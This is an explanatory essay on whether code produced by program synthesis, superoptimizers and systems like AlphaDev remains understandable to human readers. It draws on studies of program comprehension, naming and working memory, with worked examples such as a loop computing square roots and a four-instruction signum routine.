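# Whether Machine-Synthesized Code Stays Legible to Humans at Scale

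## What it means for a program to be legible

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs. A person states what a program should do, and a machine searches for code that does it. The result is text in a programming language, with every instruction explicit, so people often assume that a human could read and understand it, in a way that nobody can read the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The assumption is easiest to examine on something small. Here is a made-up function of the kind that a search might return if it could use only addition, subtraction and comparison:

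```
def f(n):
    a = 1
    b = 0
    while n >= a:
        n = n - a
        a = a + 2
        b = b + 1
    return b
```

A beginner can follow the steps of this function. It takes a whole number n, subtracts 1 from it, then 3, then 5, and so on for as long as enough remains, and returns the number of subtractions. It is harder to see that the function computes square roots, rounded down, so that f(10) is 3 and f(16) is 4, because no line contains a square or a root. The method works because the first k odd numbers add up to k², and a reader who does not already know that will not find it in the code.

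### Programs, specifications and search

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. A specification states what the program must do but not how. For f, it could be a sentence (return the largest whole number whose square is at most n) or a list of examples (10 gives 3, 16 gives 4). *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) describes the common setting, in which a grammar fixes which operators, constants and variables a program may contain and how they combine. The task is to find a program within the grammar that gives the right output for every example. Testing a candidate is quick, but finding one that passes is hard because the number of programs grows exponentially with their size. *Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) uses a basic language of only fourteen symbols, yet there are about 7.5 million possible sequences of six symbols and about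 8 × 10²² of twenty. Not every sequence is a valid program, but there are still too many to search without being selective.

Synthesized code comes from four main sources. Enumeration builds candidates systematically from the grammar, tests each complete one and stops when one passes. Evolution starts from existing candidates, varies them and keeps those that score best; *Herb.jl* (2025) describes the core step as removing parts of a program and sampling new ones in their place. Library learning adds to its own stock of functions as it solves tasks. DreamCoder is the best-known such system discussed below. *VeriBase* (2026) summarises it as solving tasks, refactoring the successful programs into reusable components and training a neural network to guide the next round. Large language models can work from a goal that a person describes in ordinary words. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*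 (2025) contrasts them with genetic programming (the main evolutionary method), which typically builds its programs from scratch.

Some systems combine synthesis methods. Narcissus, for example, prompts a language model for a few programs, adds the fragments that recur in them to the grammar, and then runs an enumerative or genetic search.

The legibility of synthesized code depends partly on what its producer selects for. A plain enumerator accepts the first program that passes, while Gauthier and colleagues kept the smallest and the fastest program for each problem. Neither method selects for readability. Language models are a partial exception, because they learn from code that people wrote and tend to reproduce its names and conventions.

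### Readable, understood, legible, checked

Code is readable if a competent programmer can say what any given line does. Every line of the function f meets this test. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) reports that some researchers liken readability to syntactic analysis and understandability to semantic analysis, roughly the difference between parsing a sentence and knowing what it means. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, also distinguishes the two and cites evidence from code and prose that they do not necessarily go together.

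To understand a piece of code, a reader must also be able to predict its output on a new input, explain that output, and change the code safely. To find f(1,000,000), a reader who knows only what each line does must trace the loop a thousand times, while a reader who has noticed the pattern of squares can answer 1,000 at once. If a colleague edits the function so that a starts at 2, the code looks almost the same, but it now subtracts even numbers and returns the largest b for which b(b + 1) is at most n. This is not the square root, but it matches the old function's output on slightly more than half of inputs, including 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15. A reader who cannot explain why f works would have trouble foreseeing this problem.

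A definition from machine learning research covers the first part of this test. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The word "efficiently" rules out working through the loop a thousand times. But the definition requires only prediction, so someone could meet it by running f on a hundred numbers and noticing that it returns square roots, without having read a line of the code. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, adopt the definition and add that people should be able to grasp the motivations underlying an algorithm's behaviour and gain new knowledge from it, which is closer to what a maintainer needs.

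It is also harder to apply to machine-made code than it sounds. Wyrich defines code comprehension as a person's deliberate attempt to infer the meaning of source code, and the degree to which the attempt succeeds, and divides that meaning into what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. A reader of human code can ask what the author was trying to do and use the answer to guide the reading. An enumerator has no intentions regarding the variable b, so f has a specification and a text but no plan connecting them for a reader to recover. Code from language models is an unclear case, because it imitates code whose authors did have plans.

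Code is legible if a competent person can come to understand it by reading it with reasonable effort. Testing this means giving such a person the code for a limited time and then examining them on it. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a measure of this kind for logic programs, which consist of rules about what follows from what. The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, can use it to classify new cases drawn at random from its domain. A related measure, inspection time, is the average time they spend studying P before classifying. The test is narrow because it doesn't measure whether people can explain or change the code, but it does test readers, whereas most claims that output is "interpretable" rest on a glance at its format.

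The idea behind legibility goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who set three standards for machine learning in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts them, a weak learner gets better with data, a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it so well that a person's own performance measurably improves beyond what that person could manage alone. Code learned from examples by a search meets the strong standard by construction, but experiments are needed to determine whether it meets the ultra-strong one.

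Some software researchers use "legible" in a narrower sense. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, use it only for visual matters such as spacing, indentation and blank lines. Formatting tools can fix these automatically, so machine-synthesized code would not be hard to understand if they were the only obstacle.

Code is checked if a test or a proof shows that it meets a specification, whether or not anyone understands it. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, complain that when a synthesizer succeeds, the code satisfies the specification but the user learns nothing about how. The guarantee is then only as good as the specification. If someone had specified f by its outputs on 6, 8, 12 and 15, the faulty version that starts from 2 would have passed too. Nazari and colleagues note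 that several programs usually fit any given set of examples, and that correct, representative specifications are hard to write. A formal proof can cover every input, but it still only shows that the code meets the specification someone wrote. Conversely, a programmer can understand an incorrect program very well, including its fault.

### Length, density and invented vocabulary

A reader can fit all of f in their head, but few programs in use are that small. What goes wrong as programs grow depends on what kind of understanding the reader was relying on. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates two kinds that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.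 Lipton was writing about machine-learned models, but the distinction also applies to programs, whose parts are lines and functions.

Length makes a program harder to simulate. Every line of a million-line program could be as plain as those in f, and every part could have an explanation, yet no one could hold the whole in mind. Lipton notes that in a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path any one input takes. Similarly, a person may be able to trace a single run of a large program and still have little idea what happens on other inputs. Lipton concedes that what counts as a reasonable time for simulation is subjective, but argues that human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that no format is intrinsically interpretable,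 and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Even a very short program can be hard to read if it is dense. In the notation that Gauthier and colleagues used to train their system, the factorial function (the product of all whole numbers up to a given one) is written as the six letters J B K F L K. J stands for a loop, B for the number 1, F for multiplication, and K and L for the two variables. Even with that key, the program is hard to follow because K means the input the first time it appears and the running product the second time. Judged by line count, it is far easier to read than f. Their system found programs for more than 78,000 number sequences, and selecting for the smallest program removes whatever the computation doesn't need, including the redundancy that helps readers.

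A program that is neither long nor especially dense can still be hard to read if it uses invented functions that the reader has never seen. Nazari and colleagues print a DreamCoder program that sorts a list of numbers using two functions, g1 and g2, which the system had built from earlier tasks. The function g2 returns the largest number in a list. The function g1 returns the nth smallest by collecting the numbers that have fewer than n others below them and applying g2 to the collection. The main function calls g1 for each position in turn. Programmers already know the standard function `max`, which does the same job as g2, but they have to work out what g2 does from its code before they can understand g1.

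Synthesized programs can have deeper layers of definitions and stranger shortcuts. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a learned game strategy in which the rule win_3_1_1 depends on win_2_1_1 and win_2, which depend on further rules. Some shortcuts in *Alien Coding* are incomplete expressions, such as K D L B, which computes nothing without other symbols around it. In the version of the system where each program defines its own shortcuts, the same name can stand for the factorial in one program and powers of two in another.

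Reducing one of these difficulties can increase another, so any single measure of size is misleading. Muggleton and colleagues needed eight rules to define "great-grandparent" in terms of fathers and mothers, but only three when they added an invented helper, p1, meaning "parent". The shorter version gave their readers only a marginally significant gain, in one experimental condition. A helper shortens the program but adds a name to interpret, and whether it helps the reader depends on how often the name recurs and whether the reader can guess what it means.

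### Legible to whom, and for what

Whether a program is legible depends on who is reading it, how much time they have and what question they are trying to answer. Changing the reader alone can change the result. Muggleton and colleagues tested their family-relation programs on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in logic programming, and most of them could correctly name every program. Of 78 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in the language the programs were written in, 32 recognised the program for "ancestor".

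The effort of understanding a program includes mental load as well as time. Ai and colleagues taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, giving some of them explanations generated from rules that a machine had learned. They proposed that an explanation must stay within two limits, one on how complex the rules are to state and one on how much a person must keep track of while following them. Explanations within these limits helped, but people given explanations outside them did significantly worse than people who learned the game with no explanation. An explicit, correct set of rules can therefore be worse for the reader than no explanation, at least in a small game under experimental conditions.

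*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) asks whether all applications have the same interpretability needs, and for code they plainly do not. Wyrich notes that developers should not always aim for a complete mental model, and that hunting a bug gives a different picture of the code than studying it in detail. A reader can tell that f always stops, because n shrinks and a grows on every round, and that it never returns a negative number, because b starts at zero and only rises. Neither conclusion requires thinking about odd numbers. A maintainer who has to make f round up instead of down does need to know about the squares, and can then make the small change of adding 1 to b if any of n is left over.

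## How people understand code, and where they stop

Experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that programmers understand a program by guessing what it is for, looking for familiar fragments that support the guess, and grouping lines into patterns they already know. They rarely work through it from the first line to the last. When these shortcuts fail, they trace the code, simulating it step by step on a particular input. The shortcuts depend on the habits and purposes of human authors, and an automated search may produce code without either.

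### Guessing the purpose

In 1983, Ruven Brooks proposed an influential account of how readers guess what a program does. In his model, as Tiemens explains in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (1989), writing a program means translating a task in the world, such as invoicing, into code through one or more intermediate stages. Understanding the program means reconstructing that translation. The reader starts with one broad guess, often from the program's name alone. A guess such as "this program produces invoices" leads to narrower ones (it must look up prices, it must add up a total) until one is specific enough to check against the code.

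The reader then scans the code for what Brooks called beacons, visible details that indicate a particular structure or operation. A typical beacon for sorting is a pair of loops around a few lines that compare two elements and swap them. Once satisfied that some lines confirm a guess, the reader counts them as explained and moves on to another guess. The reader has understood the program completely when every guess is matched to specific lines and every line is explained.

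A beacon only makes a guess more likely, since code that swaps two values might belong to a sort or to an "undo" command. If some lines don't fit the guess, the reader can change the guess or reinterpret the lines. Tiemens notes that people can rarely think of many alternative guesses, so they mostly reinterpret. This could go wrong with the square-root function f from the previous section. Its name gives no hint of its purpose, and its loop keeps subtracting from n and counts the subtractions. That is a common way to divide without a division operator, so a reader may well guess division. The line `a = a + 2` doesn't fit that guess, but the square root depends on it.

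Susan Wiedenbeck looked for evidence of beacons by having expert and novice programmers briefly study a program and then write down what they remembered. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% and 30%. Tiemens warns against reading much into the novices' reversal, because the other lines included easy ones such as `begin` and `end`, and novices mostly remembered the top of the program. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) likewise found that experienced programmers concentrate on the important areas of a program, while novices barely discriminate between areas. Wyrich adds that some beacons are single lines with a telling name, and others are larger fragments that hint at the program's main goal. Beacons can also prompt a guess that the reader had not yet made.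 A study of eight industrial developers found that they used beacons in both ways and also built up meaning from individual lines.

People can also start from what a program does when it runs. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes participants who explored a map-making program through its graphical controls and worked from there towards the underlying JavaScript. The controls helped them much as beacons help someone reading code. This approach can also work for synthesized programs with visible behaviour, however strange their code. It helps less with internal routines that display nothing.

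### Familiar plans and broken conventions

Elliot Soloway's group at Yale studied the patterns that readers of code recognise. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know "plans", which are generic fragments for common jobs, and "rules of discourse", which are conventions for combining them. The plan for a running total, for example, sets a variable to zero, then repeatedly reads a number and adds it until a stopping value appears. One rule of discourse is that a variable's name should reflect its function.

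Plans let a reader predict code before seeing it. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* reports an experiment in which experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and said what they expected next. When they saw the declaration of a whole-number variable named `I`, they inferred that it was a counter and that there would therefore be a loop. When they saw `I:=1`, they expected `I:=I+1` to follow.

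*Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)* (Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, 1983) tested how well students understand code that solves a problem in an unfamiliar way. Students with at least two semesters of programming saw a short program with one line missing and had to fill it in, without being told what the program was for. The program averaged a series of numbers ending in 99999, a marker that should not count towards the average. In the conventional version, an if-statement kept the marker out, so the total and the count both started at 0. The other version included the marker and compensated by starting the total at −99999 and the count at −1. The missing line set the starting count. In the conventional version, 37 of 47 students filled it in correctly, compared with 3 of 44 in the other.

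The unconventional version was shorter and less nested, and it scored as easier on standard complexity measures. It saved space by using the starting values for two purposes. A search that keeps the smallest program that passes, as Gauthier and colleagues' did, is likely to find such tricks.

Soloway and Ehrlich gave tasks of this kind to novices and experts. The experts did better overall but, as Détienne recounts, their performance suffered more than the novices' on unconventional programs. When they made mistakes, they tended to write the line that the conventional version would have needed. So expertise in human code may transfer poorly to code produced by a search, and an expert may not notice the problem.

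Memory experiments show how much of an expert's advantage depends on the way code is arranged. In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) showed 53 people a 31-line program five times, for two minutes each. Half saw the normal program and half saw the same lines in random order. After each viewing, the participants wrote down what they could remember. Experts remembered more of the normal program than beginners did, and the gap widened with each viewing, but the difference was not significant for the scrambled version. Only six participants were experts, three for each version, so the result would be weak on its own, but Ben Shneiderman had found the same pattern in 1976.

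McKeithen and colleagues then asked 22 people to memorise 21 keywords of a programming language and recite them repeatedly, and inferred from the order which words each person grouped together. Beginners grouped the words by spelling or strung them into little stories, one of which included "true is real then false". Experts grouped them by their roles in programming, and their groupings were very similar to one another. This shared organisation helps explain why one programmer can read another's code. It doesn't include functions invented by a system, such as DreamCoder's g1, until somebody learns them.

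Détienne describes a rival to the view that readers work mainly from plans. On this account, they first identify the loops and branches, then combine these into larger structures, and only then work out what the structures are for. If so, readers would find synthesized code with ordinary loops and branches easier to begin understanding than the plan experiments suggest. The evidence supports both views to some extent. Beth Adelson inferred from recall how experts grouped pieces of code, and found that some groups shared a purpose and others shared a procedure.

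Small violations of expectation can mislead readers even in very short programs. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten programs, none longer than 24 lines. About 63% of the answers were perfect. One program printed "Done counting" on every round of a loop. Python ignores blank lines, but when two of them came before that instruction, 59% of people wrongly placed it outside the loop, compared with 15% when there was no gap.

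Another of their programs filtered two lists and then printed the numbers common to the original lists. Of the people who saw it, 22% compared the filtered lists instead, and those with more Python experience were more likely to make this mistake. One participant explained that using the filtered lists had seemed the logical next step. Experience helped overall, though. Hansen and colleagues had expected experienced programmers to overlook unusual starting values in code that resembled a standard sum and product, but the data did not support this.

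### When tracing is the only option

A reader who recognises nothing in the code can still trace it. Tracing f(10) means going round the loop three times and updating three variables each time. Each step is easy, but the reader has to remember the current values while calculating the new ones. This uses working memory, which psychologists estimate can hold about four chunks, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as a single item.

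Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured how much people can hold in working memory when reading code. They showed 15 people ten variable-value pairs such as `x = 4`, for two seconds each, and then asked for all the values. People remembered about seven on average, with wide variation. In a second experiment, people traced a program of simple additions and subtractions, seeing each line only once. They made their first mistake at around the eighth line. Of 101 mistakes, 53 matched the answer you would get by swapping the values of two variables, so people often seemed to remember the values but not which variable each belonged to.

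Looking back at the code helps, but it takes time and people still lose their place. In a third experiment, Crichton and colleagues blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer to track where people looked. People worked down from the top in roughly half of the trials. In the rest, they started from the final result and looked up whatever it depended on, which meant going back to each line 1.37 more times on average. This difference disappeared when the researchers split similar calculations into functions.

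These programs were random arithmetic with no recognisable purpose, and Crichton and colleagues expect people to behave differently on code that solves a familiar problem. This limits how far the results apply to ordinary software but makes them more relevant to synthesized code, some of which is just as unfamiliar to its readers. The variables in these programs also never changed once set, whereas those in f change on every round.

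Recognition gets around the limit by making chunks larger. In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) argued that programmers recognise what a group of statements does, treat the group as one item, and combine such items until they have covered the whole program, rather than absorbing it line by line. Someone who recognises a sort can forget its loop variables and remember only that the list is now in order. Under this theory, a reader may understand a program at one level but not another. A beginner, for example, might follow every detail of f without seeing the overall pattern.

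### Evidence from brain imaging

Functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from blood flow, gives some independent support for this account. In 2017, Janet Siegmund and colleagues used it to compare people who could apply prior expectations to code with people who had to build up its meaning from individual statements. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that working from expectations produced lower activation, which the researchers took as a sign of less mental effort.

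To find which brain systems people use to understand code, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a graphical language for children. Each person predicted the results of short code problems and of similar problems written in English sentences. Code produced a stronger response than sentences in the multiple demand system, a network active in many kinds of hard thinking, including working-memory tasks. The brain's language regions responded less to code than to sentences, and no more to ScratchJr than to nonsense words. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* studied fifteen people with at least five years of programming experience and found that the regions active during code comprehension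 overlapped with those used for formal logic, which are distinct from the language network.

Code's resemblance to text can be misleading. Fluent readers of English have a brain system specialised for sentences, but Ivanova and colleagues found no brain region specialised for code. They caution that most of their participants had been programming for only a few years, and that large programs might involve other regions.

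Ivanova and colleagues asked people to predict the output of Python code. In half of the problems they replaced the English variable names with Japanese words, and the brain's language regions responded no differently, even in people who knew no Japanese. They point out that the meanings of the names were irrelevant to the answer. Names matter more when the reader is trying to work out what the code is for.

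### Good names, missing names and wrong names

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, gave 72 professional developers short pieces of code, each containing a mistake. The identifiers were whole words, abbreviations or single letters. Developers found the mistakes about 19% faster with whole words. Abbreviations were not significantly better than letters, so an abbreviation may help little when the reader has to work out what it stands for.

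The benefit comes from the information a name gives about the code. In their first memory experiment, Crichton and colleagues used random nouns such as "cave" and "cherries" to name half of the variables, and people remembered the values of those variables no better than the values of variables named with letters.

A misleading variable name can be worse than a meaningless one. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from production code, with either the original variable names or single letters. On three of the six methods, the original names gave no significant advantage. Avidan and Feitelson attribute this to poor and misleading names, which led some developers to misunderstand what the code did. With single letters, developers at least knew that they had to read the code. The sample was small,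 but none of the original names had been invented to confuse readers.

Hansen and colleagues saw something similar with function names. One of their programs passed a variable to functions called `add_1` and `twice`, which calculated new values and then discarded them, so the variable stayed at 4. About half of the participants answered 22, the value it would have if the functions did what their names suggested.

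Enumerative and evolutionary searches usually produce code with arbitrary names or none, which slows readers down and removes their easiest way to make a first guess about what the code does. Adding names afterwards may fix this, but only if they are accurate, and the same applies to names restored to machine code. Language models follow human naming habits, so their names look familiar and a wrong one is especially easy to trust.

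### Why readability scores miss understanding

One way to pick out legible programs automatically would be to combine length, layout and names into a score. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino et al., 2017) tested 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developers themselves, and found that none captured understandability. The measures included established scores for readability and complexity. The researchers compared them with 324 evaluations by 46 participants, who read Java methods. Each evaluation recorded whether the participant said they understood the method, how long they took, and how well they answered questions about it.

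Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2018 to test whether a combination of measures might predict understanding, though each had failed alone. They found small but statistically significant relationships between understanding and some features of syntax and documentation, and built a classifier that was slightly able to distinguish code people understood from code they did not. They concluded that a useful score might be possible with more data. The reanalysis weakens the claim that measurable features are unrelated to understanding, but it does not provide a score that could replace asking readers.

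Peitek and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 19 people as they read short programs, and compared the scans with 41 measures of code complexity. The measures only partly explained mental effort. Longer code required more attention, and code with a larger vocabulary, meaning more distinct symbols, put more load on working memory. When synthesized code uses invented helper functions, it becomes shorter but gains vocabulary, so it requires less attention but more working memory.

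Scores of this kind also don't account for the reader. A pair of loops is a beacon only to readers who have seen it before, and a count of lines or symbols can't include that. For example, almost nobody could complete the version of the averaging program that scored better.

### What the text leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments used programs that fit on one screen. In larger software, related lines are often far apart. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, studied plans whose parts are scattered through a program, and warned that a maintainer who relies only on local clues can misunderstand the code. The maintainer may recognize every fragment without seeing how the fragments connect.

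Maintainers rely on local clues because they seldom have time for anything else. In 1986, David Littman and colleagues watched experienced programmers modify a program of about 250 lines. Those who traced the flow of data and control through the whole program before changing anything were more successful than those who studied only the parts they thought they needed. Tracing a million lines this way is hardly possible, so even careful programmers work from partial knowledge on large systems.

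Knowledge of a codebase is often concentrated in a few people. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino et al., 2016) uses the edit histories of 133 popular open-source projects to estimate how many people would have to leave before more than half of a project's files had lost their main authors. For 65% of the projects, the estimate was one or two. Authorship is only a rough guide to understanding, since people forget their own code and learn other people's, but a project with so few main authors depends heavily on knowledge that its files can't replace.

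A newcomer to such a project can learn some of that knowledge from experts. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes a tool that shows novices where expert programmers looked while reading the same codebase. The tool requires an expert who already knows where to look, and there may not be one for newly synthesized code.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is this kind of knowledge, which he called a theory of the matters at hand, and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is as it is, and can see how to change the program when requirements change. Naur held that documentation cannot fully convey the theory.

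Naur's evidence was two cases from industry. In the first, one group set out to extend another group's compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). The new group had the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the original group. Several of its proposals still ignored facilities the compiler already had, and would have ruined its structure with patches. The original group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it for years diagnosed faults from their own knowledge and the annotated code, while other groups, who had documentation and training, regularly had problems that the experienced programmers could easily solve.

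Naur's conclusion was stronger than two anecdotes can support, since they cannot show that a theory is impossible to recover from text. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved, and said a new team should usually discard the text and solve the problem from scratch. If that is right, code from an enumerator is dead from the start, because nobody ever held a theory of it.

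For some programs, such as the function f, the answer may be less bleak. The explanation of f is a mathematical fact about odd numbers, which a reader can discover whether or not anyone had it in mind when the code was produced. Other explanations depend on decisions. If an invoicing program waits 30 days before sending a reminder, the reason may be a law, a contract or an arbitrary choice, and studying the number won't reveal which. A maintainer could at least ask a person who wrote that line, but if a search chose the number because it fitted the examples, the maintainer has to ask whoever supplied them.

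## Superoptimized code and machine-discovered low-level algorithms

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. People can often explain its output even though nobody planned it, as with the square-root function f. The output is also about as compressed as code can get, so it shows how compression affects a reader's ability to understand code.

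These tools mostly produce assembly language, in which each line is one processor instruction. A typical instruction adds, compares or copies numbers held in registers, the small set of slots for the numbers the processor is working on.

### Searching in order of length

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described the first superoptimizer. The user supplies a working machine-code program as the specification. The tool then generates every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until it finds one that matches. Because it searches in order of length, no shorter match exists within the set of instructions it may use.

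The slow part was deciding whether two programs compute the same function. Massalin's first version turned each candidate into a logical formula and compared the formulas. It tested about 40 programs a second, which was enough for programs of up to three instructions. The second version ran each candidate on a few inputs instead. For a function that returns the sign of a number, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, and most wrong candidates fail on one of those. The superoptimizer then ran the remaining candidates on every number from −1024 to 1024. This version tested 50,000 programs a second and found programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

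Massalin also skipped any candidate that contained a wasteful sequence, such as copying X to Y twice, since a shorter program would do the same job. Passing the tests did not prove a program correct, so Massalin read the programs that passed and had yet to find a wrong one. This check relied on human understanding, which was practical because the programs were only 4 to 13 instructions long.

### The sign of a number in four instructions

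The sign function, signum, returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A compiler turned the obvious version, which uses two if-statements, into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin estimated that most programmers writing assembly by hand would need eight instructions, and clever ones six. The search found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps.

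The number starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1. The program relies on the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets when the result of an addition is too large for the register or when a subtraction has to borrow.

| Instruction | Effect | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | doubles d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
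| `subx.l d1,d1` | subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | replaces d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The processor stores negative numbers with a 1 in the top bit, so doubling one pushes that 1 into the carry flag. Subtracting d1 from itself gives 0, and subtracting the carry as well gives −1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise. The third instruction sets the carry for every input except zero. The values it leaves in d0, 9 and −14, are not used. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative input, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive input.

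Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" but explained it in one paragraph, much as above. The explanation doesn't mention −2,147,483,648, the lowest number that fits in the register, and Massalin's tests stopped at −1024. Doubling that lowest number gives 0, but the third instruction still sets the carry because it also subtracts the carry left over from the second. The program therefore handles this input correctly, though a reader could follow the published explanation without knowing why.

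Some of what a reader learns from signum helps with other programs. Massalin noticed that its first two instructions, which extract the sign of a number, also appear in the shortest program for absolute values. Another short sequence selects one of two values depending on a third, and it appears in the programs for both the minimum and the maximum. These idioms resemble the plans that experts recognise in ordinary code, except that a search found them first. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, prints Massalin's three-instruction signum for Intel processors. It copies the sign of the number into a second register, negates the number, then doubles the second register and adds the carry. Anyone who has worked through the 68020 version can understand this one almost immediately.

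Massalin advised using the tool on small sections of a program, "while retaining the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". Massalin used it this way to help write `printf`, the standard C function for printing text, in only 500 bytes. Someone maintaining such code will find occasional opaque fragments inside a structure that a person designed.

### Sorting three numbers

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev brought this kind of search to wide attention in 2023. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system treats writing assembly code as a single-player game. Each move adds one instruction to the program. The player sees the program so far and what it has done to the registers and memory on a set of test inputs, and earns reward for correct output and for short or fast code. A neural network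 trained on earlier games steers the search towards promising moves.

AlphaDev's main targets were routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting routines call repeatedly. The best human versions were sorting networks, which compare fixed pairs of numbers in a fixed order and swap any pair that is the wrong way round. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five used 42, compared with 46. For four numbers, both used 28.

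The three-number routine saves one instruction through what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, describe it as something that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". Call the numbers A, B and C. The routine first puts B and C in order, so B ≤ C. The standard network then computes the minimum of A, B and C for the first position. But since B ≤ C, the minimum of A and B is enough, and one copying instruction can be removed. If B and C were not in order first, the shortcut could fail. With 3, 5 and 1 as A, B and C, the shortened steps would return 3, 5, 3 and lose the 1.

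One outside reader did think the published code contained a mistake. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, justine (2023), a C library author, translated the fragment into 13 runnable instructions, gave them 3, 1, 2 and got back 2, 1, 3. A comment in DeepMind's C++ code seemed to explain the result, saying that the fragment only finishes a sort and assumes the second and third numbers are already in order. But 1 and 2 are in order, so that assumption can't explain the failure. Tracing the translation shows that, for three different numbers, it works only when the second and third arrive in descending order, apparently because the translation reversed the comparisons. An experienced programmer missed this error in 13 instructions, even with a correct description of what the fragment does.

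The code that most people will read is much easier to follow than the fragment. DeepMind's team reverse-engineered the routines into C++ before contributing them to a standard library that millions of developers use. The team turned the shortcut into a function named `__partially_sorted_swap` and wrote the assumption about the second and third numbers above it. The search had supplied neither the name nor the stated assumption. For five numbers, the team started from a 43-instruction routine because it gave more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one.

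AlphaDev's larger finds were easier to describe. VarSort4 sorts a list of up to four numbers. The human version checks the length and calls a separate routine for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's version sorts two numbers with the usual routine, but for longer lists it sorts the first three numbers first. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that only has to put that number in place. When the search optimised for length, AlphaDev's version had 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the human version. The design fits in a small flow chart, but anyone changing the simplified routine would still have to understand its instructions.

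### Shortest with which instructions?

Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and, like AlphaDev's, contains no jumps.

The 15-instruction program makes all three comparisons first and combines the results into a number from 0 to 7. It then uses a table to find where each input belongs. Two of the eight combinations are impossible (for example, A ≤ B and B ≤ C, yet C < A), and the table holds 9s in those places. The program is shorter partly because the instruction count excludes the table, whose 24 bytes of bare digits need their own explanation. Neri wrote the equivalent line of C beside every instruction.

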